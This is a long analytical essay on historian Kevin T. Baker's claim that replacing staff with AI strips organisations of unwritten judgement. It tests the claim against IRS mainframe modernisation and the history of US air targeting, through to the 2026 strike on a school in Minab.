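# Kevin T. Baker's argument that AI cannot replace what institutions know

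## What Baker claims, and the terms of the argument

Kevin T. Baker is a historian of computing who writes Artificial Bureaucracy, a newsletter about the history of computers in government. In essays since 2023, Baker has argued that large organisations work only because people in them exercise judgement that the official procedures leave out, and that reformers who automate the procedures can remove this judgement without realising it. The argument bears on any plan to replace public servants with AI systems. Baker has mostly applied it to older machines, though, and much of the dispute is about how far it applies to today's language models.

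### Baker's earlier work

Baker came to the subject through computer models of the world. Baker's history dissertation, *World Processor* (2019), written at Northwestern University under Ken Alder, is about World 3, the simulation behind *The Limits to Growth*. That 1972 report made harrowing predictions about where economic growth would lead and set off an international row. Baker traced the first decade of the global modelling profession through Western Europe, Latin America, the United States and Japan, partly by reconstructing the old models. Baker wrote in *World Processors*, a summary of the work in progress, that the modellers' new methods were inseparable from their efforts to gain legitimacy. They needed people to trust a computer's output during a political fight, and they developed techniques to earn that trust. Baker's personal website also lists a postdoctoral position in computer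 science at Berkeley and earlier jobs at the National Archives and in information technology.

Baker's January 2019 essay in *Logic* magazine, "Model Metropolis", examined a more familiar simulation, the video game SimCity. In a passage quoted in Legally Sociable's *The urban theory behind SimCity* (2019), Baker describes how the game's designer, Will Wright, came across *Urban Dynamics*, a 1969 book by the electrical engineer Jay Forrester. Wright used Forrester's theory of how cities grow and decline to turn static maps of buildings and roads into a working model. World 3 also came out of Forrester's method, which connects the essay to the dissertation. In a later post on the game, the coding platform Glitch noted that Forrester's city had "no neighborhoods, no parks, no roads, no suburbs", and no racial or ethnic conflict. According to Glitch, Baker's essay linked Forrester's predictions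 to the Nixon administration's "benign neglect" of poor city dwellers.

BatesLine's *Logic Mag* (2019) disagreed, arguing that Forrester was closer to the truth than Baker because the planners of the 1960s had destroyed neighbourhoods that had grown up in a more hands-off age. That may be fair as a judgement of urban policy, but it doesn't address the observation that a formal model can omit most of what people would call a city and still guide the officials who govern one. Baker's later work builds on that observation.

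### The comparison between AI and bureaucracy

Baker launched the newsletter in August 2023 as a long-term history of government computing between 1945 and 1995. The opening post, which Roughly Daily's *Bureaucracy defends the status quo* excerpts at length, starts inside a US tax office and ends with AI. In it, Baker complains that promoters and critics of AI both mistakenly picture technology as an autonomous force that arrives from outside and takes over decisions. Governments had by then been computerising their work for some seventy years, and according to Baker, the outcome had always depended more on negotiation, conflict, administrative inertia and the choices of individual users than on the technology itself.

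Baker's thesis about AI grows out of a remark by another historian of computing, Michael Mahoney. In Baker's paraphrase, to study the history of software is to learn "how groups of people came to put their worlds in a machine". If software holds a group's picture of its own work, Baker argues, then people are wrong to compare machine intelligence with a single human mind. They should compare it with "methods of bureaucratic knowledge and action", meaning roughly the forms, categories and files through which an office can know things that no single clerk knows.

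Mahoney's remark fits the software of 1945 to 1995 better than it fits a language model. A programmer at a tax agency had to describe the agency's work in code. A language model's developers instead train it on an enormous mass of text, most of which concerns no particular office. Other writers think the comparison still holds. The computer scientist Ben Recht, who admires Baker's essays, writes in Theory of Computing Report's *The Poetics of Bureaucracy* (2026) that no computing technology is more bureaucratic than the large language model. Recht takes the reasoning from the political scientist Henry Farrell, who is developing an idea called coarse graining with Cosma Shalizi. In physics, coarse graining means averaging out detail to get a simpler but still useful description. A bureaucracy does something similar when it lets a manager in one place decide without understanding the details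 everywhere else, and a language model does it to the written culture in its training text.

Baker is not alone in making this comparison. Farrell came close to it before Baker's launch. In *Shoggoths amongst us*, published on Crooked Timber in July 2023, he described state bureaucracies, like markets and democracy, as impersonal means of processing knowledge at a level of complexity no individual could grasp. McQuillan, at Goldsmiths in London, calls AI an upgrade to the existing bureaucratic order.

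The resemblance between machine intelligence and bureaucratic knowledge also doesn't, by itself, count against replacing officials with AI. One could just as well conclude that a bureaucracy ought to be about the easiest thing for AI to replace. To turn the resemblance into a warning, Baker needs further claims about what organisations know that their rules do not contain.

### The terms

In this report, a bureaucracy is an organisation that works through written rules, files, fixed roles and a hierarchy. The term is neutral and covers private firms as well as the state, so it includes an insurance company's claims department as well as a passport office. Institutional capacity is an organisation's ability to do its job, including in cases the writers of its rules did not foresee. A school has it, for example, if lessons continue after a burst pipe closes half the classrooms.

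Discretion is an official's freedom to interpret a rule, notice an exception or delay a decision. A librarian uses it to waive a fine for a reader just out of hospital. Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard publication on city government, describes discretion as a range of choices allowed within the rules, and distinguishes it from abuse, such as when an employee resists a policy merely because they disagree with its goal. The distinction is useful because people who want to automate an office often have the abuses in mind, and the librarian's kindness and a colleague's favouritism can look identical in the statistics on unpaid fines.

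Tacit knowledge is the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know how to do but cannot fully put into words. For example, a nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse without being able to say how they know. Writers often stretch the term to cover anything that happens not to be written down. Crooked Timber follows the economist Friedrich von Hayek in applying it to the disorganised knowledge of supply and exchange on which an economy runs. Some of that knowledge is like the nurse's, but some is more like that of a caretaker who has learned which boiler valve sticks and could easily write it down. The difference matters for automation because the nurse's knowledge cannot be handed over in a document, while the caretaker's is lost only if nobody records it.

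A large language model (LLM), such as Claude or GPT, is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to process and produce language. A tenant might use one to rewrite a lease in plain English. Many AI systems are not LLMs, including the image-recognition systems in military targeting that Baker has written about.

### The argument in five premises

Baker has never set the argument out as a numbered list. A reconstruction that draws on the launch post and two later essays goes like this:

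1. Organisations depend on knowledge that is not in their written rules.
2. This knowledge is inseparable, in practice, from particular people, laws, machines and routines.
3. Formal procedure hides it.
4. Those who automate the procedure therefore remove the knowledge without noticing.
5. So an AI system in place of staff reproduces the procedure without the capacity.

Baker comes closest to stating his whole argument in *Kill Chain*, a March 2026 essay in Artificial Bureaucracy about the American air strike that hit an Iranian school. The Guardian published a revised version. Baker gives Premise 1 almost word for word in the essay, writing that organisations that run on formal procedure need someone inside the process "to interpret rules, notice exceptions" and recognise when the categories no longer fit the case.

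Premise 3 also appears, in a stronger form than in the list. Baker holds that procedure exists to eliminate discretion, or appear to, because an organisation that admitted relying on judgement would lose the authority that comes from appearing to follow rules. Baker calls this the "bureaucratic double bind". The idea of coarse graining suggests a kinder explanation, that rules leave out detail because people could not coordinate at scale if they had to attend to all of it. Both explanations can be true of the same rulebook, and under either, someone who later treats the rulebook as a complete description of the operation will make mistakes.

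The evidence for premise 2 is a single agency. In the launch post, Baker calls the US tax service a "cyborg bureaucracy", an entanglement of law, hardware, software and clerical labour, and adds that people negotiate and fight over all government systems. The description extends easily to other old organisations with old computers, but it might not fit a young agency with little inherited machinery.

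Premise 4 in the list goes further than Baker does. Baker writes in *Kill Chain* that an organisation's unacknowledged flexibility "can be removed by anyone who mistakes it for inefficiency". The word "can" leaves room for a careful reformer who finds out what the staff actually do before changing anything. Baker plainly believes that the builders of the Pentagon's targeting software did not take this care, but one example does not justify the "therefore" in the list.

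Premise 5 is an inference by Baker's readers. Baker doesn't state it as a general claim about language models in the launch post or the later essays, and some of Baker's writing is in tension with it. Baker says the language model in the targeting system "was never what mattered". *Context Widows*, an Artificial Bureaucracy essay on LLMs in science, opens by rejecting the whole debate about what such models can do. Baker comes closest to the premise with the phrase "encoded bureaucracy", which means procedure in software that runs exactly as written, but Baker uses it to describe targeting software.

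Others, including Anastasopoulos, have come closer to saying it. *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* argues that governments that rapidly replace civil servants with AI risk losing "accountable, reason-giving bureaucratic discretion". But the mechanism differs from Baker's. Anastasopoulos worries that algorithmic tools govern by statistical regularity, so they mishandle atypical cases and weaken a citizen's claim to individual consideration. Such a tool does not copy the rulebook, and it could depart from the written rules and still fail the unusual applicant.

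"Tacit knowledge" is mostly a term readers apply to Baker's argument. In *Kill Chain* he writes of judgement, discretion and interpretive work, and the difference affects what a remedy would look like. If automation destroys knowledge, better records or training data might restore it. But judgement in Baker's sense also requires being in a position to act on it. A system could detect that a case looks wrong and still change nothing if its owners have given it no way to stop the process, and much the same is true of a junior clerk.

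### A strong and a weak reading

The strong reading of premise 5 is that AI can never substitute for an organisation's staff, because a machine cannot acquire what they contribute. The weak reading is that current attempts at substitution remove things the people in charge do not see, which leaves open that somebody might do it better.

One clear case of an AI system that handled unforeseen situations as well as the staff it replaced would refute the strong reading, and every advance in what models can do makes such a case more likely. It would not refute the weak reading, which is about how organisations automate work. To refute that, a critic would have to show that reformers usually learn what their staff do before removing them, or that little goes wrong when they don't.

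Baker's text favours the weak reading. In *Context Widows* Baker grants that in a different institution LLMs might help researchers synthesise literatures and connect distant fields, and says that some already use them this way. Someone who thought the technology incapable in principle would be unlikely to write that. A defender of the strong reading could point to *Kill Chain*, where Baker says without qualification that an organisation cannot function without judgement, but Baker does not ask there whether a machine could supply it. In the same essay Baker says that a decision, in the older sense, is a choice for which a person could be held accountable. This might support a strong reading, since a machine could perhaps judge well and still be unable to answer for the judgement.

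The weaker claim has support even on accountability. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, examine what they call ethics sinks, arrangements in which responsibility is lost once an AI system enters the hierarchy. They deny that AI makes these inevitable and attribute them to designers' choices about both the technology and the institution. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, are closer to the strong reading. They deny that even human-level AI offers the prospect of a truly post-human bureaucracy.

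Farrell cites DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive, as a current example of the kind of attempt the weak reading describes. Its staff used LLMs and software agents for government tasks, often with very bad results. In Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell argues that the project was partly brought about by a dubious strand of thinking about AI that treats bureaucracy as little more than centralised coordination. Reformers who believe this have no reason to look for anything else an office might be doing.

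Both readings also assume that nothing else replaces the capacity lost when a reformer removes the staff and their unwritten knowledge. The five premises do not include this assumption. It is safe for conventional software, which contains what its programmers put in. A language model, however, is trained on text from outside the organisation, including many memoirs, court judgments and complaints about how offices really work. That text might make up for some of the staff's general knowledge, but it is much less likely to include what they knew about their own office.

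Sahil Lavingia, an advocate of the opposing view, claimed in 2026 that one person with AI agents can now "metabolize an entire bureaucracy" by working through all its regulations, moving its records to new systems and stripping out its layers. Regulations and records are the written part of an organisation, and Baker would expect to find the unwritten part in the layers. As proof, Lavingia cites the work of small in-house teams at the US tax service, the agency with which Baker began.

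## Knowledge that is not in the files: the US tax agency's computers

Baker began with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), whose Individual Master File holds the tax records of every individual taxpayer in the country. Sahil Lavingia, who now works on the program, writes in Every's *After automation* that it went live in 1962 and runs on millions of lines of assembly code, which is so close to a processor's own instructions that few programmers still learn to read it. A sister program, the Business Master File, covers companies. Nobody has managed to replace the Individual Master File in sixty years, so it seems a good test of Baker's first two premises, that organisations depend on unwritten knowledge and that this knowledge is tied to particular people, laws and machines.

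### Tapes to Martinsburg

The extracts from Baker's launch post in Roughly Daily describe the agency's service centre in Atlanta. Clerks sat at terminals linked to a mainframe in another room, and so many cables ran across the floor that people walked above them on a metal gangway. The data left on magnetic tape. Planes carried tapes from centres all over the country to National Airport in Washington, and trucks took them on to Martinsburg, a West Virginia town of about 14,000 people, where the master-file computer read them. The first version of this computer was nicknamed the "Martinsburg Monster". According to Baker, its problems frequently stopped work at offices across the continent.

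Roughly Daily dates the visit to 1998, which is probably wrong. Baker compares the agency of 2023 with the agency "as it was in the 1980s", and the terminals on the desks came from Sperry, a company that disappeared in a merger in 1986. Baker also describes what "you'd notice" on walking in, so the passage may be a historian's reconstruction rather than an account of a real visit. The agency still used tapes in 1990, when an IRS official told the Los Angeles Times that it had to order up a tape to look at a tax return (*IRS in Stone Age, but Who's Complaining?*).

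In Baker's "cyborg bureaucracy", job descriptions, union agreements, administrative law and code have grown around one another. Suppose the agency wants to update accounts in the master file daily instead of weekly. Clerks who handle errors would receive them on different days, so managers would have to change the shifts, and the union agreement may limit how they do it. Notices would go out on different dates, and some legal deadlines run from those dates. Someone has to know all this before changing the code, which is why Baker compares modernisation to delicate surgery.

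Hundreds of other IRS applications depend on the master file, according to Government Executive's *IRS lacks transparent plans to leverage tech* (2026). Michael Faulkender, who was acting commissioner for part of 2025, says in the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS IT overhaul set to finish by 2028, former official says* that each time Congress created a new programme in the tax code, the IRS built a separate system for it that didn't exchange data with the existing ones. McGee argues in *Mainframing America*, a history dissertation on federal computing from 1940 to 1985, that mainframes changed how the whole US government operated by making new administrative practices routine.

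But most of the things on Baker's list, such as statutes, union agreements and job descriptions, are written down. Dave Guarino, whom Willison (2023) quotes, says that much of the substance of government "is in fact text", and thinks language models could have a large effect for that reason. So the entanglement supports premise 2 but does not establish premise 1, which requires that IRS staff know things they never recorded.

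In an account of an IRS mailroom that REDEF reposted, a manager says of the machine that opens and sorts paper returns, "Only one guy knows how to fix the thing". The manufacturer no longer exists, so an employee makes the spare parts on site. In *19 Years at the IRS and I Still Dread Tax Season*, a post on the personal blog Retire Before Dad, the blogger describes spending five years inventing complicated returns and feeding them into the electronic filing system to find bugs before the season opened. Someone who does that for five years presumably gets a feel for which odd combinations of forms will break the system, and it's unlikely that all of that knowledge reaches a manual.

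The best-documented loss of knowledge is less useful to Baker's argument. The IRS's *Capital Investment Plan*, a budget document for fiscal 2027, warns that incoming staff are increasingly unfamiliar with the old programming languages and data structures, and that the staff who do know them are eligible to retire. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, raised staff attrition as a concern about a taxpayer database. National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS must accelerate modernization of its critical legacy systems* suggests that this database could be the master file. But a programming language is far from tacit knowledge, because it comes with manuals that AI models have learned from. Faulkender makes this point when he says that perhaps people no longer know how to program in those languages, but AI does.

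Some unwritten know-how also isn't worth keeping. Faulkender says that when a tax professional calls about a client, the IRS agent spends much of the call piecing the return together from about 18 systems. Knowing where to look is a real skill, but agents wouldn't need it if a single screen showed the whole return. The agency has been trying to build that screen since Obama's second term. Baker warned in Artificial Bureaucracy about reformers who mistake judgement for inefficiency, but searching through these systems seems to be simply inefficient.

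### Why the replacements failed

Baker says the master file has survived because of the entanglement and because Congress has long starved the agency of money. Faulkender said of the delay, "For 35 years, the IRS was five years away from its IT modernization."

An earlier attempt failed in the late 1970s, when the IRS tried to move to an online system. Worries about individual privacy "stopped that in its tracks", the former commissioner Roscoe Egger told the Los Angeles Times. The agency could do little except add capacity to its existing system, and in the mid-1980s it ran short anyway. A breakdown at its Philadelphia centre hurt tens of thousands of taxpayers. The next redesign suffered from changes of leadership and disagreement inside the agency about whether the new design would serve its mission, according to Tax Notes' *The Modernization Program That Would Not Die*. The IRS approved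 a plan in 1988, with phases due in 1994 and 1998, but this didn't go as intended either. By 2023, GAO was reporting that the agency had spent hundreds of millions of dollars updating the master file, according to The Jackpot's *House Democrats Demand Answers on IRS's AI Use to Manage Taxpayer Data*.

Then the IRS briefly had plenty of money. In 2022 the Inflation Reduction Act gave it $79.4 billion for all purposes, according to *Progress of Information Technology Modernization Efforts for Calendar Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA). By March 2025 Congress had cut this to $37.6 billion, according to Thomson Reuters' *Amid budget cuts AI could play role in IRS modernization*, which cites TIGTA. The IRS can hardly plan a long project around such swings in funding, so Baker is right to blame Congress for part of the trouble.

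A lack of money can't be the whole explanation, because the agency didn't spend all it had. GAO's *IRS IT Modernization* lists modernisation programmes with significant underspending in fiscal 2024. That might reflect slow hiring, or caution about funds that Congress could take back, but an agency short only of money would have spent more of it. The inspector general also found that the IRS had no agency-wide plan for replacing old systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *IG Report Highlights Lack of Plans for Replacing Legacy Systems at IRS*. New leaders also kept changing course. In 2025 they stopped an in-house project to digitise paper returns after the agency had spent $61 million on it.

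All this is hard to describe as missing knowledge. People other than the clerks knew about the privacy objection of the 1970s. The IRS lacked permission then, and in the 1980s it lacked agreement. Baker does say that modernisers need political knowledge too, but the history still fits premise 2 much better than premise 1.

Lavingia offers a third explanation, that the agency kept the master file because rebuilding it was more work than any human team could do, not because anyone liked it. If so, a machine that can read assembly code all day removes the obstacle, and unwritten knowledge was never much of a barrier to replacing the file.

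### Polanyi's paradox and learning from examples

The usual reason to doubt that a machine could pick up everything a rebuild requires comes from Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face from thousands, for instance, without being able to say how. Polanyi gave another example in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). Cyclists stay upright by steering into the fall, along a curve whose sharpness, for a given tilt, is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. They don't know this rule, and someone who memorised it would still fall off.

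The economist David Autor applied the idea to computers in a 2014 paper, *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*. A programmer has to spell out each step of a task, so tasks whose steps nobody can state are hard to automate. Autor used this to explain why computers had taken over much routine clerical work but little of the work of managers or cleaners.

The objection is that this reasoning applies only to programs that consist of explicit rules, such as the master file. Developers give a machine-learning system examples, and a training process adjusts it until its outputs fit them, so nobody has to state the rule. Autor had already discussed machine learning as a way round the paradox and was unsure how far it would go. It has gone a long way since, and computers now recognise faces, which was Polanyi's own example.

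Evidence from an ordinary workplace strengthens the objection. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers at a software company, some of whom got an AI assistant trained on the company's past chats. Those with the assistant resolved about 14% more problems an hour. Novices gained the most, apparently because the assistant passed on the habits of the best workers, who may never have been able to explain what they did.

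I think it would be a mistake to conclude from this that unwritten knowledge no longer matters.

The assistant had transcripts to learn from, along with a record of which chats had gone well. Whether a machine can learn other know-how therefore depends on whether that know-how left a trace it can learn from. IRS phone staff presumably leave plenty in their call records and account notes, while the person who repairs the sorting machine may leave very little. Rare events are also a problem, because an office that faces a certain kind of crisis once in twenty years has at most a few examples of how its staff handled it. *AI as Social Technology* follows the political scientist Herbert Simon in treating both AI models and bureaucracies as means of "complex information processing". On that view, a model could in principle take over some of what an office knows, but only if it has the information.

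### What AI has delivered at the IRS

The IRS has had at least two plans for using AI on its old code. In 2025 its leaders paused modernisation and said they wanted generative AI to convert the code into modern languages, with most of the work finished within two years. But Moore and DelBene (2025), writing to the Treasury with nine other House Democrats, say officials told congressional staff in May 2025 that the agency would stop trying to modernise the source code and maintain the old systems instead. Faulkender's version is close to this second plan. He argues that if AI can work in the old languages, the IRS needn't replace working code and can concentrate on connecting the systems to one another.

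The conversion has continued. According to the IRS plan, whose latest completed item dates from March 2026, a new processing engine has run two of the master file's regular jobs since mid-2025. Programmers have also moved several runs of the "pre-posting" stage, which comes before a transaction reaches a taxpayer's account, from the old code into Java. The plan says AI tools improved the new Java code's performance, but not that they did the conversion. Work on the account store and on the runs that finalise accounts had not begun. The engine was apparently being tested before the IRS turned to AI, so it is weak evidence of what agents can do.

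Lavingia also says that the in-house teams, which use no outside vendors, are moving taxes "to the cloud and onto your phone". The phone part is true. Newsroom America's *IRS Urges Taxpayers to Start Preparing Now for 2027 Filing Season* (2026) describes an IRS app and an online account where people can see their records and arrange payments. But these are the parts that taxpayers see, and a good app can run on a very old database. Lavingia gives no delivery dates or figures for the master file itself.

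Nearly everyone who has described the project has a stake in it. Lavingia helped build it and wrote the piece for an event whose presenting partners, Lovable and Notion, sell AI products. The IRS plan is a request for money, and the agency's chief executive is promoting an "AI-first IRS" (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). The IRS technology worker who told Government Executive that managers were "shoving AI at us" without the right tools belongs to a workforce that those managers were cutting. GAO has less to gain either way, and by April 2026 it still hadn't received details of the new modernisation plan.

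None of this is a reason to doubt that agents can read and translate the code. Moore and DelBene base their worry about accuracy partly on a 2025 study of AI coding, and models have improved a lot since then. Their question about who approves the converted code, and with what qualifications, remains more relevant than their worry about accuracy. Some people who share Lavingia's dislike of outside vendors want a very different team. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tax Filing as Easy as Mobile Banking* proposes hundreds of engineers, designers and product managers working alongside the agency's accountants, lawyers and phone staff.

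### One rule about addresses

The IRS lists "logic harvesting for Address Hygiene" among its preparatory work on the master file. This presumably means working out from the old code how the system cleans up taxpayers' addresses, so that a new program can do the same. Suppose an AI agent gets this job and finds a branch that leaves an address unchanged whenever its second line starts with a certain pair of letters. The branch is hypothetical, but code this old very likely contains something like it.

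The agent can learn a lot without talking to anyone. It can work out exactly what the branch does and which records it affects. It can read in the tax code that the IRS may meet some of its duties to notify people by writing to their last known address. It can then warn that a careless clean-up could send a legal notice to the wrong place. It can also run millions of addresses through the old and new programs and compare the results. If the original change request survives, the agent may find the reason for the branch there.

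If no such record survives, the agent can't tell from the code why the branch exists or what people do with it today. The letters may have marked accounts at an office that closed decades ago, in which case the branch is no longer used, or clerks may still type them to stop the system from overwriting the address of someone hiding from a violent spouse. The code would look the same in both cases. Logs would show whether anyone still enters the letters, and a good model might infer their purpose from the accounts involved, but a clerk could explain it in a minute.

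The agent doesn't need the explanation to make a faithful copy. It keeps the branch, and whatever the clerks use it for still works. This is a real problem for Baker's argument, because the old program records sixty years of decisions, and a translation that behaves identically preserves them even if nobody understands them. The conversion to Java appears to be mostly this kind of translation. But Lavingia wants institutions "totally re-founded", and whoever does that has to choose which branches to drop. Comparing the new program's outputs with the old one's won't settle that choice, because the outputs are supposed to change.

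Baker's claim can hold even if AI reads assembly code perfectly. For that, there must be something a clerk could explain in a minute that matters to taxpayers, that a machine couldn't infer from the traces, and that the people in charge don't ask about. On the strong reading of the claim, no amount of asking would be enough, which the address rule doesn't support. The weak reading requires only that reformers fail to ask, or ask too late. A small team with AI agents could spend more time on interviews than a team that had to read the code by hand, provided the people who know the answers are still there. About 40% of the agency's IT staff left in 2025, according to its technology chief in Slashdot's *IRS Loses 40% of IT Staff, 80% of Tech Leaders*.

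## Judgement that organisations cannot admit to: the history of air targeting

A reformer at the tax agency can ask a clerk what a rule is for, but asking may not help in the organisations that Baker's *Kill Chain* covers, because their staff have a reason to describe their own judgement as rule-following. The title is the military's term for the steps between detecting something and destroying it. Baker goes through decades of attempts to shorten those steps as evidence for premises 3 and 4, that formal procedure hides judgement and that people who automate the procedure remove the judgement without noticing.

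### The double bind

In Artificial Bureaucracy, Baker explains the "bureaucratic double bind" roughly as follows. Rules never fit every case, so someone has to decide what they mean in unusual ones. But if the organisation admitted that the result depended on who was on duty, it would lose authority, because people who lost out would have grounds for complaint and critics would call the decision political. Staff therefore go on using judgement and describe it as following the procedure. A reformer who later reads the files finds only the procedure, so if an official spent an hour on a step that should take five minutes according to the manual, the other 55 minutes look like waste.

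Baker draws on the historian Theodore Porter to explain why organisations so often replace judgement with numbers. Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that numbers are easier to defend, not that they are more accurate. A bank clerk who refuses a loan on a hunch has to justify the hunch, but one with a credit score can just point to the score. Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) adds that managers want control. Workers who both plan a job and do it can make choices that managers can't govern, so managers take the planning away and leave them to follow instructions. Lucy Suchman showed in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) how formal procedures obscure the work that produces their results. In Baker's reading, plans always look complete afterwards because whatever didn't fit their categories has been left out.

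Baker's claim that an organisation cannot admit to judgement is the doubtful step in the argument. The US Air Force's 1998 targeting guide described the best analysis as "reasoned thought with facts and conclusions, not a checklist". Baker quotes this to show how far practice fell short of doctrine, but in the same passage an armed force admits in print that targeting depends on judgement, with no obvious loss of authority. Commanders also openly have the power to refuse a strike. Admitting to judgement is probably harder for a benefits office, where a claimant can complain that another official would have paid.

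For the military, Baker has a simpler explanation available, one that doesn't require anyone to hide their judgement. Jon Lindsay, a Navy intelligence officer during the Kosovo war, later studied special operations targeting in Iraq. He found that once staff had put a target on a PowerPoint slide, it became harder to question as more work went into its file. Staff had many ways to build up a target and far fewer to inspect it.

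### Karp and the beehive

Alex Karp runs Palantir, the data company that builds the Pentagon's main targeting software. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), he writes that "software is now at the helm" and admires bees, whose scouts bring information back to the hive without weekly reports or meetings. Baker thinks Karp has misunderstood the purpose of meetings, where people interpreted the procedure and could point out that a target no longer fitted its category.

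Palantir's software keeps the formal part of the process. Its screen resembles a project-management board, where targets move from left to right through columns for stages of review and rules of engagement (the orders on when forces may fire). According to Baker, Karp believes he is destroying bureaucracy but has kept the procedure and removed only the discretion. Baker writes that an encoded bureaucracy "does not bend", so it breaks when a case doesn't fit.

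Baker's argument is more convincing about what the software contains than about what judgement has been lost. Officers still choose from the options the system ranks, and in some set-ups a second officer has to approve the choice. Baker acknowledges relying on public material such as product demonstrations and training documents, which show how few clicks it takes to process a target but not how long an officer thinks between clicks.

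### Four campaigns

In the late 1960s the US Air Force wanted to stop supplies moving south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, which was hidden under jungle. Operation Igloo White, which cost about a billion dollars a year, scattered 20,000 acoustic and seismic sensors along the trail. IBM computers at an air base in Thailand analysed the signals and predicted where convoys would be, and aircraft bombed those places. The sensors could detect vibrations but couldn't distinguish a truck from an ox cart. The North Vietnamese played recordings of engines near the sensors and hung buckets of urine in the trees to set off the chemical detectors. The Air Force claimed 46,000 trucks destroyed or damaged. According to the CIA, the claims for a single year exceeded the number of trucks believed to exist in all of North Vietnam. When reconnaissance flights couldn't find the wrecks, Air Force personnel invented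 a "Great Laotian Truck Eater" to account for them.

The truck count fits Porter's theory well. It was a poor measure, but according to Baker nobody outside the programme had the standing to challenge it. The count is weaker evidence for premise 4, because Igloo White didn't replace people who had been doing the job properly. Nobody could see the trucks before the sensors arrived either.

Automation of this kind did not cause the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Baker takes the story mainly from Lindsay's book *Information Technology and Military Power*. During NATO's air war over Kosovo, General Wesley Clark demanded 2,000 targets, and the CIA nominated a Yugoslav procurement agency. Its analysts had a street address but no coordinates. They worked out a location from three outdated maps and chose a building 440 metres from the right one, which the Chinese embassy had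 recently moved into. The State Department knew about the move, but the military's database of facilities didn't include it.

Several reviews then approved the target, each relying on the one before, so one mistake looked like several independent confirmations. On the night of the strike, an intelligence analyst phoned headquarters with doubts but, when asked specifically about collateral damage, couldn't put a concern into words. The strike went ahead and killed three Chinese journalists.

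The phone call is the closest example in *Kill Chain* of Polanyi's tacit knowledge. An experienced person sensed that something was wrong, but the procedure made no allowance for a doubt without a stated reason. That supports premise 3. But the Belgrade strike also shows that an organisation can keep all its people and still not benefit from their judgement. Someone who wanted to automate targeting could also cite the case, since a program that checked the coordinates against a current list of embassies would probably have stopped the strike.

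Baker's best evidence that slowness can be useful comes from Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe's study of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The British officers who led some of the shifts in the coalition's air operations centre reconsidered the risks before approving a strike, while American leaders pressed ahead. Fyfe credited the difference partly to the "more reserved, conservative personalities" of the British. Their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. In Artificial Bureaucracy, Baker concludes that this reconsidering, which later reformers would measure as delay, was the mechanism that caught mistakes.

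The British also worked under stricter rules of engagement, so fewer risky strikes would have got through whatever the officers' temperament. Baker doesn't say how many strikes each nation's shifts approved, and a shift that approves few strikes will tend to have few accidents. Rules of engagement are written down, so a programmer can put them into software. If they account for most of the difference in accidents, the lesson is to write stricter rules, not to protect judgement. But Fyfe notes numerous occasions on which the British officer in charge stopped the operation from getting ahead of itself, so judgement probably accounts for some of the difference.

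Baker compares this with the record of Marc Garlasco, the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting in the same invasion. Garlasco ran the fastest targeting cycle the US had yet operated and recommended 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders, none of which killed its intended target. This shows that speed doesn't help when the intelligence is wrong, though a slower cycle might have done no better, since leaders in hiding move around.

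The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its analysts had more drone footage than they could watch. Google took the contract but gave it up after more than 4,000 employees signed a protest letter in 2018, and Palantir replaced it. From 2020 the US Army tested the resulting system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In the exercises, 20 soldiers using Maven handled the same volume of targeting work as about 2,000 people had during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By 2024 the stated goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour.

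This goal of 1,000 decisions an hour allows 3.6 seconds per decision. If the 20 soldiers share the work and one soldier handles each target, each makes 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds. If two soldiers have to look at each target, each has 36 seconds per target. A staff of 2,000 working at the same overall rate would have two hours of staff time for every target.

American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That is about 42 an hour, and 20 people working round the clock could have spent nearly half an hour on each target. Baker writes that nobody was going to run a web search on a target "at a thousand decisions an hour", but that rate was the goal of an exercise, and the campaign ran much more slowly.

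### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least two American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Baker traces the strike to a Defense Intelligence Agency database entry that nobody had updated since at least 2013. The entry classed the building as a military facility because it had once been part of the Revolutionary Guard compound next door. A wall separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times. The school had its own website and appeared in Iranian business listings and on Google Maps.

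Estimates of the death toll have fallen. Baker gave 175 to 180, and Iran's ambassador to the United Nations said at least 175, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Iranian state media put the toll at 168, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). In April the prosecutor of Minab county revised this to 156, including a six-month-old fetus. Airwars (2026), which records civilian deaths in war, reports the revision and has identified 157 dead by name, 123 of them children. A UN fact-finding mission reached the same two figures. Baker also wrote that most of the dead were girls, which seems to be wrong, since the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the pupils.

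Much of the early coverage was about Claude, Anthropic's language model. Prospect, for instance, wrote that the US military had used Anthropic's tools to identify targets that included the school. Baker bases his view that the language model never mattered on how Maven works. The system uses computer vision to find objects in satellite images and sensor fusion to combine them with radar and drone data. Both techniques are years older than LLMs. Palantir added a language model in late 2024 to summarise documents and answer queries, and the Pentagon could swap one company's model for another's with little trouble.

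The Decoder describes the system differently, reporting that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) is closer to Baker's account and describes Claude as scanning documents for a system that can itself suggest targets. The database entry was wrong in either case. But if Baker is right about the software, the Minab strike is evidence about automated targeting and only weak evidence about replacing staff with language models.

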